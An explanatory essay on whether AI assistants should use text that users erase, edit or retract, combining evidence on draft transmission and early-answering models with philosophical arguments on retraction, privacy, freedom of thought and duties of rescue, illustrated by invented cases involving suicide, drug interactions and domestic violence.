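# Whether AI assistants should act on text that users delete, edit or take back

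## What an assistant can see of text that was never sent or was taken back

Withdrawn text is text that a person typed for an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and then took back. Users often erase a sentence before sending it, reword a question they have already sent, or delete a message that already has a reply. Some software still lets the assistant, or the company that runs it, see the discarded words.

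Opinions differ on what an assistant should do with withdrawn text. On the *non-use view*, it should not act on the text. On the *duty-to-help view*, an assistant that has seen serious danger in the text should respond to the danger. The *consent view* allows an assistant to act on the text only on terms the user accepted beforehand, or after asking the user. This disagreement matters in practice only when the assistant receives the text, so a rule about erased drafts has no effect in a product that never transmits them.

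### Drafts, edits and retractions

An *abandoned draft* is text a user types into a message box and never sends. An *edited turn* is a sent message that the user replaces with a new version, and the withdrawn text is the original version. A *retracted message* is a sent message that the user later deletes or asks the assistant to disregard.

What the software receives depends mostly on whether the user presses "send". *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), a study of web tracking on 20 chatbots, describes what normally happens when a user submits a prompt. The chatbot's software combines the prompt with the company's standing instructions and the chat so far, and sends the result, called the context window, to a language model on the company's servers. The context window may also include "memories", which are notes that the software has drawn from earlier chats or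 that the user has asked it to keep. It does not include drafts that the user hasn't sent.

| Withdrawn text | What the company's servers receive | What the model receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abandoned draft | Nothing, unless a feature such as autocomplete transmits it | Nothing, in an ordinary chat |
| Replaced version of an edited turn | The whole message, at the first sending | The whole message once; after the edit, it depends on the product |
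| Retracted message that the user deleted | The whole message, then a command to delete it | The whole message once; after the deletion, it depends on the product |
| Retracted message that the user asked the assistant to disregard | The whole message, then the request | Both, for as long as they stay in the chat history |

When a user edits a sent message, the company's servers have held both versions, so software could compare them and identify exactly which words the user removed. But the model may have no sign that an edit or deletion took place, since those are actions in the interface and need not appear as words in the chat.

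### What leaves the browser before "send"

A web page's code can read the page's own text box at any moment, so a chatbot's page always has access to a draft. But there is little public evidence on whether the draft leaves the user's device.

Most of that evidence concerns ChatGPT, which has offered autocomplete in its message box. Users in *Option to Turn Off Text Suggestions/Autocomplete*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, complained that the suggestions interfered with their typing. Around March 2026, an OpenAI employee writing as MyNameIsNickT explained on the discussion site Hacker News the checks that ChatGPT runs to keep out bots. Commenters wondered whether the site was also collecting every keystroke. One looked at the browser's network traffic and reported that all the site did per key press was generate an autocomplete list. In the Chrome Web Store's *ChatGPT Wiretapper* listing,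 from June 2026, the developer says the tool records ChatGPT's suggestions as a user types by intercepting the page's network requests, which is further evidence that the suggestions travel over the network before the user sends the message.

If the suggestions come over the network, OpenAI's servers must receive at least part of the draft to produce them. That probably happened for these users, but one person's look at a traffic log and one developer's product description don't amount to a measurement. Neither shows that the draft reaches the model that writes the replies, since a server could use the text only to complete a phrase.

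OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a newer beta feature of the coding tool Codex, added on 9 October, that suggests the user's next message from the conversation so far. The user presses Tab to accept the suggestion and can edit it before sending. The description does not mention any use of text that the user has typed and erased.

*Is ChatGPT Thinking While You Type?* (Farhat, 2025), an August post on the programmers' site DEV Community, makes the stronger claim that ChatGPT sometimes answers drafts the user never sent. In the post's example, a user starts a question about ChatGPT's behaviour, replaces it with a request for an article, and gets a reply to both. Several commenters wrote that they had seen the same. The report is unverified. Farhat gives no network recording or full transcript, and describes no trial with a draft on a subject the model could not have guessed.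 A reply that seems to echo a draft has more ordinary explanations, since chat history and stored memories can both bring up a topic that the latest message leaves out. Typing and erasing a random phrase many times while recording the network traffic could settle the matter fairly easily.

A program can save a draft without sending it anywhere. According to Zulip's *Draft messages*, the chat program stores unsent messages on the user's own device for 30 days and does not copy them to the user's other devices. ChatGPT has, at least at times, made drafts harder to recover. In *Composer Autosave UX Failure*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained of losing more than 20 minutes of unsent work with no way to get it back. The complaint does not rule out a copy on a server that the user could not open.

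Companies other than the assistant's maker may also be able to read what users type. Many sites load *session replay* scripts, third-party tools that record what happens on a page so that the site's owner can watch it later. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 chatbot sites in May 2026 and found that nine passed users' exact prompts to outside trackers. On two of the sites, ZenoChat and Writesonic, the replay tool Microsoft Clarity took the prompt from the input box. A script that can read the box can read it whether or not the user presses "send", but the researchers tested only prompts that they submitted, and nobody has shown that abandoned drafts are captured this way. They also tested deletion, and on one site out of nine, Writesonic, deleting a conversation caused the page to send out a summary of it once more, by transmitting the conversation's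 title to Google Analytics.

Some tools collect erased text on purpose. A *keystroke log* is a timed record of the keys a person presses, including pauses and deletions. *Can You See Me Think?* (2025) describes a writing interface that gives a language model such a record, so that its feedback on an essay can take into account how the person wrote it. When the writer presses backspace, the interface first saves everything written up to that point. It starts a new log only after the writer has not pressed backspace for three seconds, so that a burst of deletions doesn't produce many nearly identical files. *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote* (2025) uses the same design.

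### Typing previews

For years, customer service software has offered a *typing preview*, which shows the receiver what a person is typing before they send it. The receiver is normally a human employee, whom the industry calls an agent.

Google Cloud's *Message Preview* gives the commercial reason for showing agents a customer's unsent text. An agent who sees a question being typed can look up the customer's account or check on an order before the question arrives, which shortens the call or chat. The unsent text appears in the agent's window like a sent message, but in italics, in a bubble with a dashed border and a white or transparent background, and with the label "Message Preview" in place of the time. When the customer sends the message, the bubble changes to the normal style. A manager turns the feature on with one switch, which covers every web and mobile queue.

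Other vendors transmit the text on different schedules. Oracle's *Enable Sneak Preview* describes a feature, off by default, that sends the customer's text to the agent every three seconds unless the company chooses another interval. Oracle advises companies to enable it only in line with their own privacy and security requirements. Salesforce's *onTypingUpdate()*, a reference page for programmers, describes a function that runs each time the customer changes the text in the box and receives whatever the box then contains. With the preview off, the function reports only that the customer has started or stopped typing.

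These timings determine how much deleted text is transmitted. At Oracle's default setting, a customer who types a short phrase and erases it within three seconds may never reveal it. Salesforce's design transmits the phrase piece by piece, then a shorter string after each deletion. Neither vendor describes a marker for erased words, but a program that kept each successive string could identify what was deleted and when.

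The Salesforce function also passes the text to code that might display it to an employee or forward it to a language model. A company could therefore use existing tools to let its automated assistant see abandoned drafts. The setup instructions from Google Cloud and Oracle don't include a step for telling customers about the preview, and customers who do know about it may write differently.

### Models that start answering early

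AI companies have their own reason to transmit drafts, which is speed. An ordinary language model waits for the whole request before it answers. *From Static Inference to Dynamic Interaction* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the alternatives, uses φ(t) for the amount of input available to the model when it produces the *t*-th piece of its answer. If the full input has M pieces, an ordinary model has φ(t) = M throughout its reply. In a "concurrent" system, the answer begins while the input is still coming in, so φ(t) starts lower and rises towards M.

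Dragunov, Mikhalchuk and Razzhigaev (2026), in *Answering While You Type*, apply this idea to typed requests. Their system writes a draft answer to the part of the request that it has, then revises the answer each time another sentence arrives. (This draft belongs to the machine and is different from the user's abandoned draft.) Each revision has three steps:

1. **Verify.** The system places its old answer after the longer request and runs the model over both once. This gives, for each token of the answer, the probability that the model would produce it now. A token is a word or part of a word.
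2. **Accept.** Starting from the first token, the system keeps the longest unbroken run whose probabilities clear a set threshold, and discards everything after it. For the models that write strictly from left to right, the test is whether each token matches what the model would now write.
3. **Regenerate.** The model continues from the part that survived and completes a new answer.

When the user submits, the system repeats the three steps once more. The user waits only for that last check and for any text that still needs replacing. Dragunov and colleagues therefore calculate the speedup by dividing the work needed to answer the complete request from scratch by the work that remains after submission.

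The gains depend heavily on the task. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the median number of runs one model needed after submission fell from 16 to 3, and it still solved 54.3% of the problems. The opening of a programming problem usually settles what the program must do, so an early answer remains usable. The gains were much smaller in chat, where the same model discarded its entire early answer on 82% of requests and the median request needed only about a sixth less work after submission. On three models of the more common left-to-right type, chat was at most about 1% faster at the median, and accuracy averaged over all six test sets fell by 2.8 to 6.1 percentage points. The method also multiplied the first model's total computation by 1.3 to 5.4, depending on the test.

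Companies currently seem to have little incentive to send drafts of everyday conversation to a server for this purpose. The technique is new, though, and Dragunov and colleagues recommend applying it to every request without trying to predict which ones will benefit. A company that followed this advice would process unfinished text from all its users.

Dragunov and colleagues model a request as a series S₁ ⊂ S₂ ⊂ … ⊂ Sₙ, in which each version contains the one before it, so their method cannot represent a user changing their mind and deleting a sentence. The survey's definition has the same limitation, because φ(t) can rise or stay level but cannot fall. Dragunov and colleagues also do not discuss privacy.

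If a developer ran the three steps on a request that had become shorter, the system would probably check its old answer against the remaining words and keep any opening that still fitted. The user's reply could then include text written in response to the deleted sentence, although nobody had decided to use that sentence. Some models are especially prone to keeping stale answers. When Dragunov and colleagues gave a model called Dream-7B an account of the Byzantine Empire as the supposed answer to a Python exercise, it accepted all 96 tokens, because its input includes each token it is scoring. A developer could avoid the problem by discarding the early answer whenever the user deletes something, but the user would then wait as long as usual for a reply.

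Early answering does not require a server. *PredGen* (Li and Grover, 2025), an earlier system for speech, begins preparing its reply while the user is still talking and is designed to run entirely on the user's own machine. It cut the delay before the spoken reply roughly in half. Such a system processes words that the user may later take back, but the company need not receive them.

### Three cases

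Three invented cases, one for each kind of withdrawn text, make the choices concrete.

In **Case A**, a user types "I don't want to be here any more", deletes it, and asks for help with a resignation letter. The deleted sentence is an abandoned draft. "Here" may refer to the job, and the request supports that reading. The sentence may also be about suicide, and a person thinking of suicide might resign as well. In an ordinary chat, the model would receive only the request. It would see the deleted sentence only if a typing preview, a keystroke log or an early-answering system had passed it along.

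**Case B.** In this edited turn, a user sends "Can I take ibuprofen with my lithium?" and then changes it to "Can I take ibuprofen?" Lithium treats bipolar disorder, and its effective dose is close to its toxic dose. According to the US prescribing information for ibuprofen, the drug can slow the kidneys' removal of lithium and raise its level in the blood. The shorter question therefore has a more reassuring answer than the original. The user may have wanted a simpler reply, preferred not to mention a psychiatric medicine, or been asking for someone else by the time of the edit.

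**Case C.** A user sends "My partner hits me", then deletes it. This is a retracted message. The company's servers received the full sentence, and the model may have answered it before the user deleted it. The meaning is clearer than in case A. The reason for the deletion is harder to guess, and one possibility is that the partner reads the user's phone.

### How far a response can intrude

An assistant that can see withdrawn text can respond in five main ways, which the table lists from least to most intrusive.

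| Response | Case A | Case B | Case C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the text | Write the letter | Answer the general question about ibuprofen | Carry on with the next request |
| Adjust the answer silently | Write the letter, and suggest waiting a few days before sending it | Stress the danger of lithium without saying why | Avoid any advice that relies on the partner |
| Ask | Ask whether "here" meant the job | Ask whether the user still takes lithium | Ask whether the user wants to talk about the deleted message |
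| Offer help openly | Give the number of a crisis line with the letter | Say that the first version mentioned lithium, and explain the risk | Give the number of a domestic violence service |
| Tell a third party | Alert the emergency services | Alert the user's doctor | Alert the police |

"Ignore" needs a strict definition, because otherwise almost any reply could count as ignoring withdrawn text. An assistant ignores withdrawn text if it gives the same reply it would have given someone who wrote only the remaining words. An assistant that lists lithium among the common interactions whenever anyone asks about ibuprofen is therefore ignoring the first version in case B, even though the user still gets the warning.

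The responses are ordered by what happens to the withdrawn words. If the assistant silently adjusts, it uses the words without mentioning them to the user. If it asks about them, it brings them back into the conversation but lets the user say what they meant. Openly offering help goes further, because the assistant is acting on its own conclusion about what the user needs. Once a third party knows, the user has lost control of the words, and no later explanation can fully restore it.

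Ranking silent adjustment below asking is open to dispute. A user who is asked a question at least learns that the assistant saw the text, and can correct a mistake. If the assistant adjusts silently, someone in case B who stopped taking lithium a year ago might get an oddly alarming answer and never learn why. Anyone who minds concealment more than being confronted would reverse the order.

A less intrusive response can still be more dangerous. In case C, displaying a domestic violence service's number on a shared phone could do more harm than a discreet call to a trained adviser, even though the call ranks as more intrusive.

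## The case for leaving withdrawn text alone

The non-use view holds that an assistant should ignore withdrawn text in all three cases, even when the words suggest danger. Its defenders can draw on the philosophy of language, theories of privacy and the human right to freedom of thought. Hardly any of that work concerns AI assistants, so applying it to a message box requires some extrapolation. The arguments also cover different kinds of withdrawn text.

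### Taking words back

In philosophy, a *speech act* is something a person does by speaking, such as promising, ordering or asking. Speech acts change what people owe one another. An order obliges the hearer to do something, and an assertion commits the speaker to having reasons for it. Caponetto, in *Actually, Scratch That!*, defines retraction as a speech act that makes such effects "no longer valid". Someone who takes back a request gives up the right to have it met and to complain if it isn't.

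Only the speaker can take back what they said. Kukla makes this point in *The Ethics of Retraction*, building on earlier work with the philosopher Dan Steinberg, and adds that social conventions make some things much easier to take back than others. People can usually withdraw a question or a request just by saying so, but a promise is harder to withdraw because someone may be relying on it. Most of what users type to an assistant is questions and requests, so by convention they can usually take it back. If a user asks an assistant to book a flight and then writes "never mind", the assistant shouldn't book it.

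The argument is stronger for an abandoned draft than for a question that the user asks and then takes back. Caponetto holds that people can retract only what they have done. A user who abandons a draft never asked the question in it, so the user has nothing to retract, and the draft never entitled the assistant to do anything.

An edited turn is closer to what Caponetto calls *amendment*, in which a speaker adjusts an earlier speech act without cancelling it. One of Caponetto's examples is a witness at the O.J. Simpson trial who first testified that a woman "clung" to him, then corrected this to "collapsed". He was still testifying, just as the user in case B is still asking about ibuprofen, and the new version is now the question to answer. But the old version also implied that the user takes lithium, and the user didn't deny that by leaving it out of the new version.

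Pressing "delete" may not amount to a retraction, although retracted messages look like the clearest case for leaving text alone. For Caponetto, the audience has to recognise that the speaker is taking something back. A model cannot recognise this if nothing in its input shows the deletion. A sincere retraction also requires that the speaker wants to undo the original act. A user in case C whose partner reads the phone may want to hide the words from the partner without wanting to take them back from the assistant. A typed request to disregard the message would be much less ambiguous.

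A deletion also doesn't show that the words were false. Egan (2023), in *Norms and Effects for Assertion and Retraction*, asks whether retraction is a distinct speech act or whether people always retract by performing another one, such as asserting the opposite. Kukla argues that taking back a claim doesn't commit the speaker to its opposite, because people also take back claims they still believe, for instance to avoid having to defend them. So even if the user in case C has stopped saying that the partner is violent, they have not said that the partner is harmless.

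The non-use view limits how an assistant acts on withdrawn text, but doesn't require it to forget the text. This answers the obvious objection that a hearer cannot unhear, a point Caponetto and Kukla both accept. In Caponetto's terms, retraction is "retrospective" but not "retroactive". It ends the earlier act's effects on what people owe each other, but it can't change the fact that the act happened, so a retracted insult still hurts.

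*Nevermind* (Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues, 2024) models retraction as returning the "common ground", roughly what the participants in a conversation take for granted, to an earlier state computable from the record. People can't do this to their own memories, but a company can come close by rebuilding an assistant's context window without the withdrawn message, the reply to it and any stored memory of it.

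Bussière-Caraes and colleagues also treat retraction as a proposal, which the hearer can reject. That would seem to let the assistant refuse a user's retraction. Kukla replies that if retractions were only proposals, people who said they were retracting something would not actually be retracting it. But Kukla agrees that hearers sometimes refuse to accept a retraction. If someone says "I am hungry", hears an offer to stop for food, and then claims not to be hungry, the other person will probably still believe the first remark.

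Friends sometimes act on words that a speaker has taken back, and doing so can be kind. A defender of non-use can reply that the friend acts openly, and that the speaker knows the friend heard and can insist on taking the words back. The speaker also chose to make the remark. Reading an abandoned draft is more like taking a torn-up letter out of the bin, which few people would accept even from a friend.

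The argument still has a limit. A speaker who retracts a claim stops backing it, but the claim may still be good evidence. Kukla discusses an invented scientist, Zane, who blames a paint factory for killing trout and tries to take this back when the company considers him for a well-paid job. Kukla judges that Zane no longer vouches for the claim, but that other people may still cite him as evidence for it. By the same reasoning, an assistant in case C should not treat the user as still standing by the deleted sentence, but the theory does not stop it from taking the sentence into account. The non-use view needs an argument about information to rule that out.

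### The norms of a message box

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, introduced the theory of *contextual integrity* in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). In this theory, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people share it. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a patient, who can appropriately discuss a physical condition in a medical setting but not a salary.

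*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each information flow by five parameters. An analyst fills in all five for the familiar practice and the new one, then looks for differences. For a message box, the comparison might look like this.

| Parameter | A message the user sends | A draft the page transmits during typing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject (whom the information is about) | Usually the user | Usually the user |
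| Sender | The user | The user, perhaps unknowingly |
| Recipient | The assistant and its company | The same, though the user may think there is none |
| Type of information | Words the user settled on | Words the user may go on to reject |
| Transmission principle (the condition on which it flows) | The user decides to send | The software sends automatically |

People who write letters expect that nobody receives what they haven't sent, and most users probably bring that expectation to a message box. A page that transmits drafts before the user sends them violates it.

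For Nissenbaum, this creates a presumption against the new practice, which further evaluation can overturn. That evaluation weighs the interests of the people affected, then ethical and political values, and finally the purposes of the setting. A user whose draft reaches the assistant may get faster replies or, occasionally, help in an emergency, but loses the chance to decide what to reveal. That loss also counts against the practice when values are weighed, because it reduces the user's autonomy. The purposes vary with the product. A tool that gives feedback on how someone writes has a good reason to look at deletions, while a general chatbot has much less reason to.

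Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear where their information will go may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. Someone wording a question to an assistant about a psychiatric drug might react the same way. But Nissenbaum accepts that the purposes of healthcare can override a patient's wishes, as when doctors pass information to public health officials to contain a disease. Contextual integrity therefore supports a presumption against using withdrawn text, but not an absolute rule. It is also harder to apply to an assistant that gives medical, legal and cooking advice in one conversation, since each subject has its own norms.

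The argument is weaker for edited turns and retracted messages. The user sent both, so the original flow was proper, and any wrong lies in how the assistant uses the words later. Nissenbaum's five parameters don't cover later use. She reports that a collaborator, Anupam Datta, has urged her to add a sixth parameter for it, and she is "increasingly persuaded". With that addition, a norm could allow an assistant to receive a message but use it only until the user edits or retracts it. Whether users hold such a norm is an open question. It seems most plausible for edits, because the edit button exists to replace one message with another.

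Nissenbaum's work also gives a reason why an assistant shouldn't use information just because it already has it. If the norms let Facebook learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, then in her view that restriction would still apply even if Facebook could infer the orientation from other data. By the same reasoning, a company that can recover the word "lithium" by comparing two versions of a question is still bound by any restriction on learning it that way.

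### Room to form a thought

A related argument concerns how being watched affects people. *Intellectual Privacy* (Richards, 2008) argues that free speech depends on having somewhere private to develop ideas first. *The Dangers of Surveillance* (Richards, 2013) divides this theory into a normative claim and an empirical one. The normative claim is that people should be free to make up their own minds, which requires protection for thinking, reading and talking to confidants. The empirical claim, which needs its own evidence, is that people who know they are being watched drift towards conventional ideas.

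Richards writes mainly about the state, but he insists that corporate and government surveillance are parts of one problem. He adopts the sociologist David Lyon's broad definition of surveillance as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details", which can be for protection as well as influence or control. By that definition, a company that scanned every draft for signs of suicide would be conducting surveillance, however good its motives.

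The theory of intellectual privacy fits abandoned drafts well, since people use them to try out sentences they may not believe. It fits sent messages less well, because an assistant that received "My partner hits me" is in the position of a confidant, and intellectual privacy mostly protects a conversation with a confidant from outsiders. For sent text, the theory is a better argument against alerting a third party than against raising the subject again with the user.

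Richards quotes the judge Richard Posner, who objected that a computer cannot invade privacy by sifting data because it "is not a sentient being". Posner added that the sifting keeps most private data away from human readers. His objection partly answers complaints about autocomplete, if a server finishes a phrase and discards the text at once, but it is weaker when the software replies to the user. An assistant that changes its advice after reading a deleted sentence affects what the user then thinks and does, even if no human reads the sentence. Richards's second worry about surveillance, that it gives the watcher power over the watched, applies here whether or not the watcher is conscious.

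### Whether a draft is part of thinking

Some defenders might go further and say that a draft is itself thought, which international law protects more strongly than speech. Shaheed (2021), in *Freedom of thought*, a report to the UN General Assembly, explains that states can limit expression on certain grounds but can never interfere with thought, even in a public emergency. Shaheed suggests that the right protects people from having to reveal their thoughts and from being punished for them, including for intentions they never carry out. If drafts had this protection, hardly any danger would justify a state reading them, and a defender could ask companies to meet the same standard.

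The claim has some support. Shaheed quotes the Supreme Court of Canada's remark that in many cases "our thoughts become choate only through their expression", meaning that they take shape as we express them. *The right to freedom of thought* (O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023) adds the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's theory that thinking starts as conversation between a child and an adult and only later becomes silent. On that theory, some speech creates a thought instead of reporting one. The user in case A may have typed the sentence to see whether it was true, and erased it because it wasn't.

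Law has sometimes protected private writing for similar reasons. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, mentions "papers" separately, and Holland (2018) traces this to a connection between private writing and freedom of thought. According to Holland, American law no longer reflects that connection and gives personal papers no more protection than other potential evidence.

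The claim has several problems, though. Some drafts are finished messages that their writers lost the nerve to send, and the text alone won't show which ones. A draft may also be part of thinking only while the user is working on it. In *What Is Thought and What Makes It Free?*, O'Callaghan and Shiner (2025) defend "extended thought", in which a person thinks by means of something outside the head, such as a diary. They draw on the "trust and glue" criteria, which are roughly that the person keeps the thing at hand and relies on it. A message box may meet these criteria while the user is typing, but a copy of an erased sentence on a company's server does not, because the user can't consult it and has stopped relying on it. The copy is better described as a record of thinking, and Shaheed notes that diaries and similar records already have qualified protection under the right to privacy.

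Another problem with the argument is that it could also apply to text users don't withdraw. O'Callaghan and Shiner want to protect "thoughtspeech" too, in which people think aloud together. If talking to an assistant can count as thoughtspeech, then the messages a user sends and doesn't withdraw are also thought, and the assistant could hardly be useful without acting on them. Any reason to treat withdrawn text differently would have to come from the act of withdrawing it, which leads back to the arguments about retraction and privacy. O'Callaghan and Shiner would give absolute protection only to extended thought that serves self-government and thoughtspeech that serves truth-seeking.

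Freedom of thought provides a good argument against an assistant silently adjusting its advice because of deleted text. Shaheed lists questions for judging whether an influence on someone's thinking is manipulative, including whether the person consented, whether a reasonable person would notice the influence, and whether one side has much more power. An assistant that silently adjusts its advice does badly on all three. One that openly asks about the deleted text does better, so the argument doesn't rule out asking.

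### Not seeing and not using

The non-use view has two versions. In the stricter one, the assistant should not see withdrawn text at all. In the other, it may see the text but must not let it affect what it does.

Ignoring withdrawn text, in the strict sense, means that every reply is exactly as likely as if the user had never written it. Let *w* be the withdrawn text, *r* the rest of the conversation and *y* any possible reply. The condition is then

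P(*y* | *r*, *w*) = P(*y* | *r*) for every *y*.

An assistant that does not receive *w* meets this condition automatically. The condition is hard to meet for a model that has *w* in its context window, because everything in the window can influence the output, and an instruction to ignore a sentence does not remove it. A developer could check whether a model meets the condition by comparing many replies generated with and without *w*, but users have no practical way to do this.

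Keeping withdrawn text from the model is therefore more trustworthy than having the model ignore it. This is simple for abandoned drafts, since the page can keep them on the user's device. With edited turns and retracted messages, the model has already processed the text once, so the most a company can do is leave it out from then on. This is separate from the right to erasure, which concerns the copies a company keeps. If the user explicitly asked the assistant to disregard a message, the company would have to leave out that request too, or the model would receive an instruction to ignore a message that was no longer there.

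The objection that silence can be a choice that harms someone also applies differently to the two versions. An assistant that sees a suicidal sentence and writes the resignation letter anyway has information about a particular person and does nothing with it. Whether it then has a duty of rescue is the central issue for the duty-to-help view, but its silence is hard to describe as neutral. If the assistant never receives the sentence, it has no such choice to make.

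A company that keeps deleted text from its assistant still has a responsibility, because it decided what the assistant would receive. A postal service may be a better comparison for the company than a person covering their ears, which a critic might suggest. A postal service could prevent some harm by opening every letter, but most people would not want it to. A policy of not looking also treats all users alike and leaves them free to ask for help in a message they do send. Defenders of the policy should admit that it leaves some people without help they would have accepted but could not bring themselves to ask for.

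### Where the view is hardest to hold

Case A is the easiest of the three. The user never said the sentence to anyone, it may only be about a job, and a page that keeps drafts on the device would prevent the problem. If the sentence was about suicide, the non-use view has a terrible result, but the assistant has not ignored anything the user chose to tell it.

In case B the user has every right to change the question, but the assistant is responsible for its own answer. If it has seen the first version and replies that ibuprofen is fine, it is saying something it has reason to think is false for this user, and the user's right to change the question doesn't excuse that. The assistant can avoid this by warning everyone who asks about ibuprofen, but only because a general answer can reasonably include the interaction with lithium. If the user took a drug too obscure for any general answer to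 mention instead of lithium, the assistant could avoid a misleading reply only by not having the first version in its context, and then the user would get no warning.

Case C is the hardest. Kukla holds that a speaker can't retract a warning once the hearer knows about the danger, because the warning has already served its purpose. "My partner hits me" informs the hearer of a danger in much the same way, though it isn't phrased as a warning. Suppose the user then asks for help planning a week alone with the partner in a remote cabin. On the non-use view, the assistant should plan the trip just as it would for anyone else.

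Defenders might reply that silence protects this user, since the partner may be reading the phone. That is a sensible reason for discretion, but an assistant that stays silent for that reason is using the deleted message. An assistant that ignored the message would show a domestic violence helpline whenever it would show one to other users, even on a phone that the partner checks.

The argument that users have authority over their own speech fails completely if the deleted message is "My partner hits our son". Users can take back their own words, but that authority does not let a parent give up the safety of a child who has withdrawn nothing.

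## The case for helping when withdrawn text shows danger

If a user deletes the message "My partner hits our son" after an assistant has read it, the boy is no safer. Defenders of the duty-to-help view start from cases like this and extend the reasoning to users who are in danger themselves. They rely on a principle about rescue, an account of when people really choose the risks they run, and clinical research on suicidal people. Each of these supports asking the user a question more strongly than it supports calling the police.

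### The duty of easy rescue

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) imagines someone walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. The walker clearly ought to wade in, even though it would muddy their clothes. Singer explains this with the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so. The same principle can be applied to withdrawn text that shows danger.

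1. Suicide, poisoning and violence at home are very bad.
2. Anyone who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so.
3. By responding to withdrawn text, an assistant can sometimes prevent such harm.
4. The response sacrifices nothing of comparable moral importance.
5. So the assistant, or whoever controls it, ought to respond.

Singer also gives a weaker version of the second premise, which applies only when the rescuer would sacrifice nothing morally significant. He thinks it is enough to show that rich people should give to famine relief, but it isn't enough here. Users' control over their own words is morally significant, so the weaker version would excuse an assistant from any response that intruded on that control. The duty-to-help view needs the stronger version, in which the intrusion counts but saving a life can outweigh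 it.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's Rescue Principle, published in 1998, is less demanding than Singer's. Under this principle, failing to prevent something very bad is wrong if the rescuer could have prevented it at a slight or even moderate sacrifice. It also takes earlier rescues into account, so nobody has to give without limit. But Scanlon's wording refers to the rescuer's sacrifice, and when an assistant responds to withdrawn text, the user bears most of the burden. *When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?* argues that a duty to assist also depends on the burdens on the person helped. That matters a great deal in case C, where a message on the screen could provoke the partner.

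The third premise is where the comparison with the pond is weakest. The walker can see the child, whereas an assistant that reads "I don't want to be here any more" is more like someone who hears a splash behind a hedge. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *q* the probability that a response would prevent the harm if it is, *H* the size of the harm, and *c* the cost of the response to the user. As a rough rule, the response is worthwhile when

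*p* × *q* × *H* > *c*.

When the harm *H* is a death, even a small probability *p* can justify a response that burdens the user little, such as asking a question. Sending the police burdens the user far more, so *p* would have to be much higher to justify it. For the same reason, someone who hears a splash should look over the hedge before calling the emergency services.

### Whether the assistant or its maker owes the duty

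Philosophers disagree about whether software can have duties. The duty-to-help view doesn't depend on the answer, because the company that makes an assistant decides what text it receives, when it raises the subject of suicide and whether it can contact anyone. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) argues that AI companies are morally responsible when chatbot use leads to harm, because they keep some control over their chatbots after release and can monitor how people use them.

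In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) offers a different basis for the maker's duties. A *fiduciary* is someone, such as a trustee, who has discretion over another person's important interests and must use it for that person's benefit. Lange argues that a maker becomes a fiduciary by designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user and invites the user to rely on it over time. The maker then owes the user a duty of care, which is more demanding for a companion app that encourages users to confide in it than for a productivity tool. If Lange is right, the maker of a companion app is more like a lifeguard, who has a duty to rescue, than a passing stranger, who usually has none.

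On Lange's account, a developer also breaches a separate duty of good faith if it revises an existing assistant to suit its own idea of what is good for users without users' authorisation, even if that idea is correct. A company that suddenly began responding to deleted drafts, purely because it judged that users would benefit, could easily breach this duty. Lange makes an exception for changes that the law requires.

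The walker at the pond makes one decision about one child, but a company has to write a rule in advance for all its users, including people who deleted a joke, a song lyric or a line from a novel.

### When a choice is voluntary enough

A user who deletes a sentence seems to have decided against discussing it, so responding to it may look paternalistic. But many liberals accept a limited form of paternalism called *soft paternalism*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it permits interference only when necessary to find out whether someone is acting voluntarily and with knowledge of the facts. The standard example, from John Stuart Mill, is a person about to walk across a damaged bridge. A bystander who cannot warn them may hold them back, because they probably don't want to fall. Once they understand the danger, a soft paternalist would let them decide whether to cross.

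The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea into a test. In a passage quoted in *Mill versus Paternalism*, he allows the state to interfere with a choice when "temporary intervention is necessary to establish whether it is voluntary or not". Arneson gives a fuller version in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, where a choice has to be "voluntary enough" and the standard rises with the size and irreversibility of the possible harm. Choices are less voluntary if people make them under duress, because of a factual mistake, when too emotional to think clearly, or without careful consideration.

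On the duty-to-help view, Feinberg's test has to apply to the deletion as well as to the dangerous act. A user in case C who deletes a message out of fear of the partner is acting under something close to duress, but a user who deletes a sentence out of embarrassment has an ordinary reason for secrecy and may have thought carefully about deleting it. The text usually won't show why the user deleted it. The test therefore supports asking, and gives the assistant less reason to continue after a considered answer. If the user may die, though, one hurried "I'm fine" might not be voluntary enough to settle the matter.

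An assistant also can't justify interfering by saying the user will be grateful later. Arneson explains that Feinberg's test concerns the quality of the choice at the time, which later approval doesn't change.

Arneson thinks Feinberg gives too much weight to personal choice. He argues that a person's right against interference can be outweighed when the interference is very slight and the good to that person is enormous. A question the user can ignore is about the slightest interference possible, and it doesn't restrict anyone's liberty. The more serious objection to asking is therefore that the assistant should not have read the withdrawn sentence.

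### Ambivalence in suicidal people

The clinical argument for the duty-to-help view is that suicidal people are often *ambivalent*, meaning that they want both to live and to die. *Ambivalence model of suicidality* (Teismann, Britton and Forkmann, 2024) describes this as a struggle that can continue before, during and after an attempt. In one survey it cites, 94% of suicidal people said they had at some point debated with themselves whether to live. In another study, half of those who had attempted suicide said they were still ambivalent during the attempt. *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts* cites a larger sample of 888 people who had attempted suicide, 85.4% of whom had been ambivalent about dying.

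If the sentence in case A was about suicide, typing it and deleting it could therefore express two sides of the same conflict. Treating the deletion as a settled refusal of help would give one side too much weight, as would believing the deleted words over the remaining ones. Neither act is settled, so the ambivalence is a reason to ask the user.

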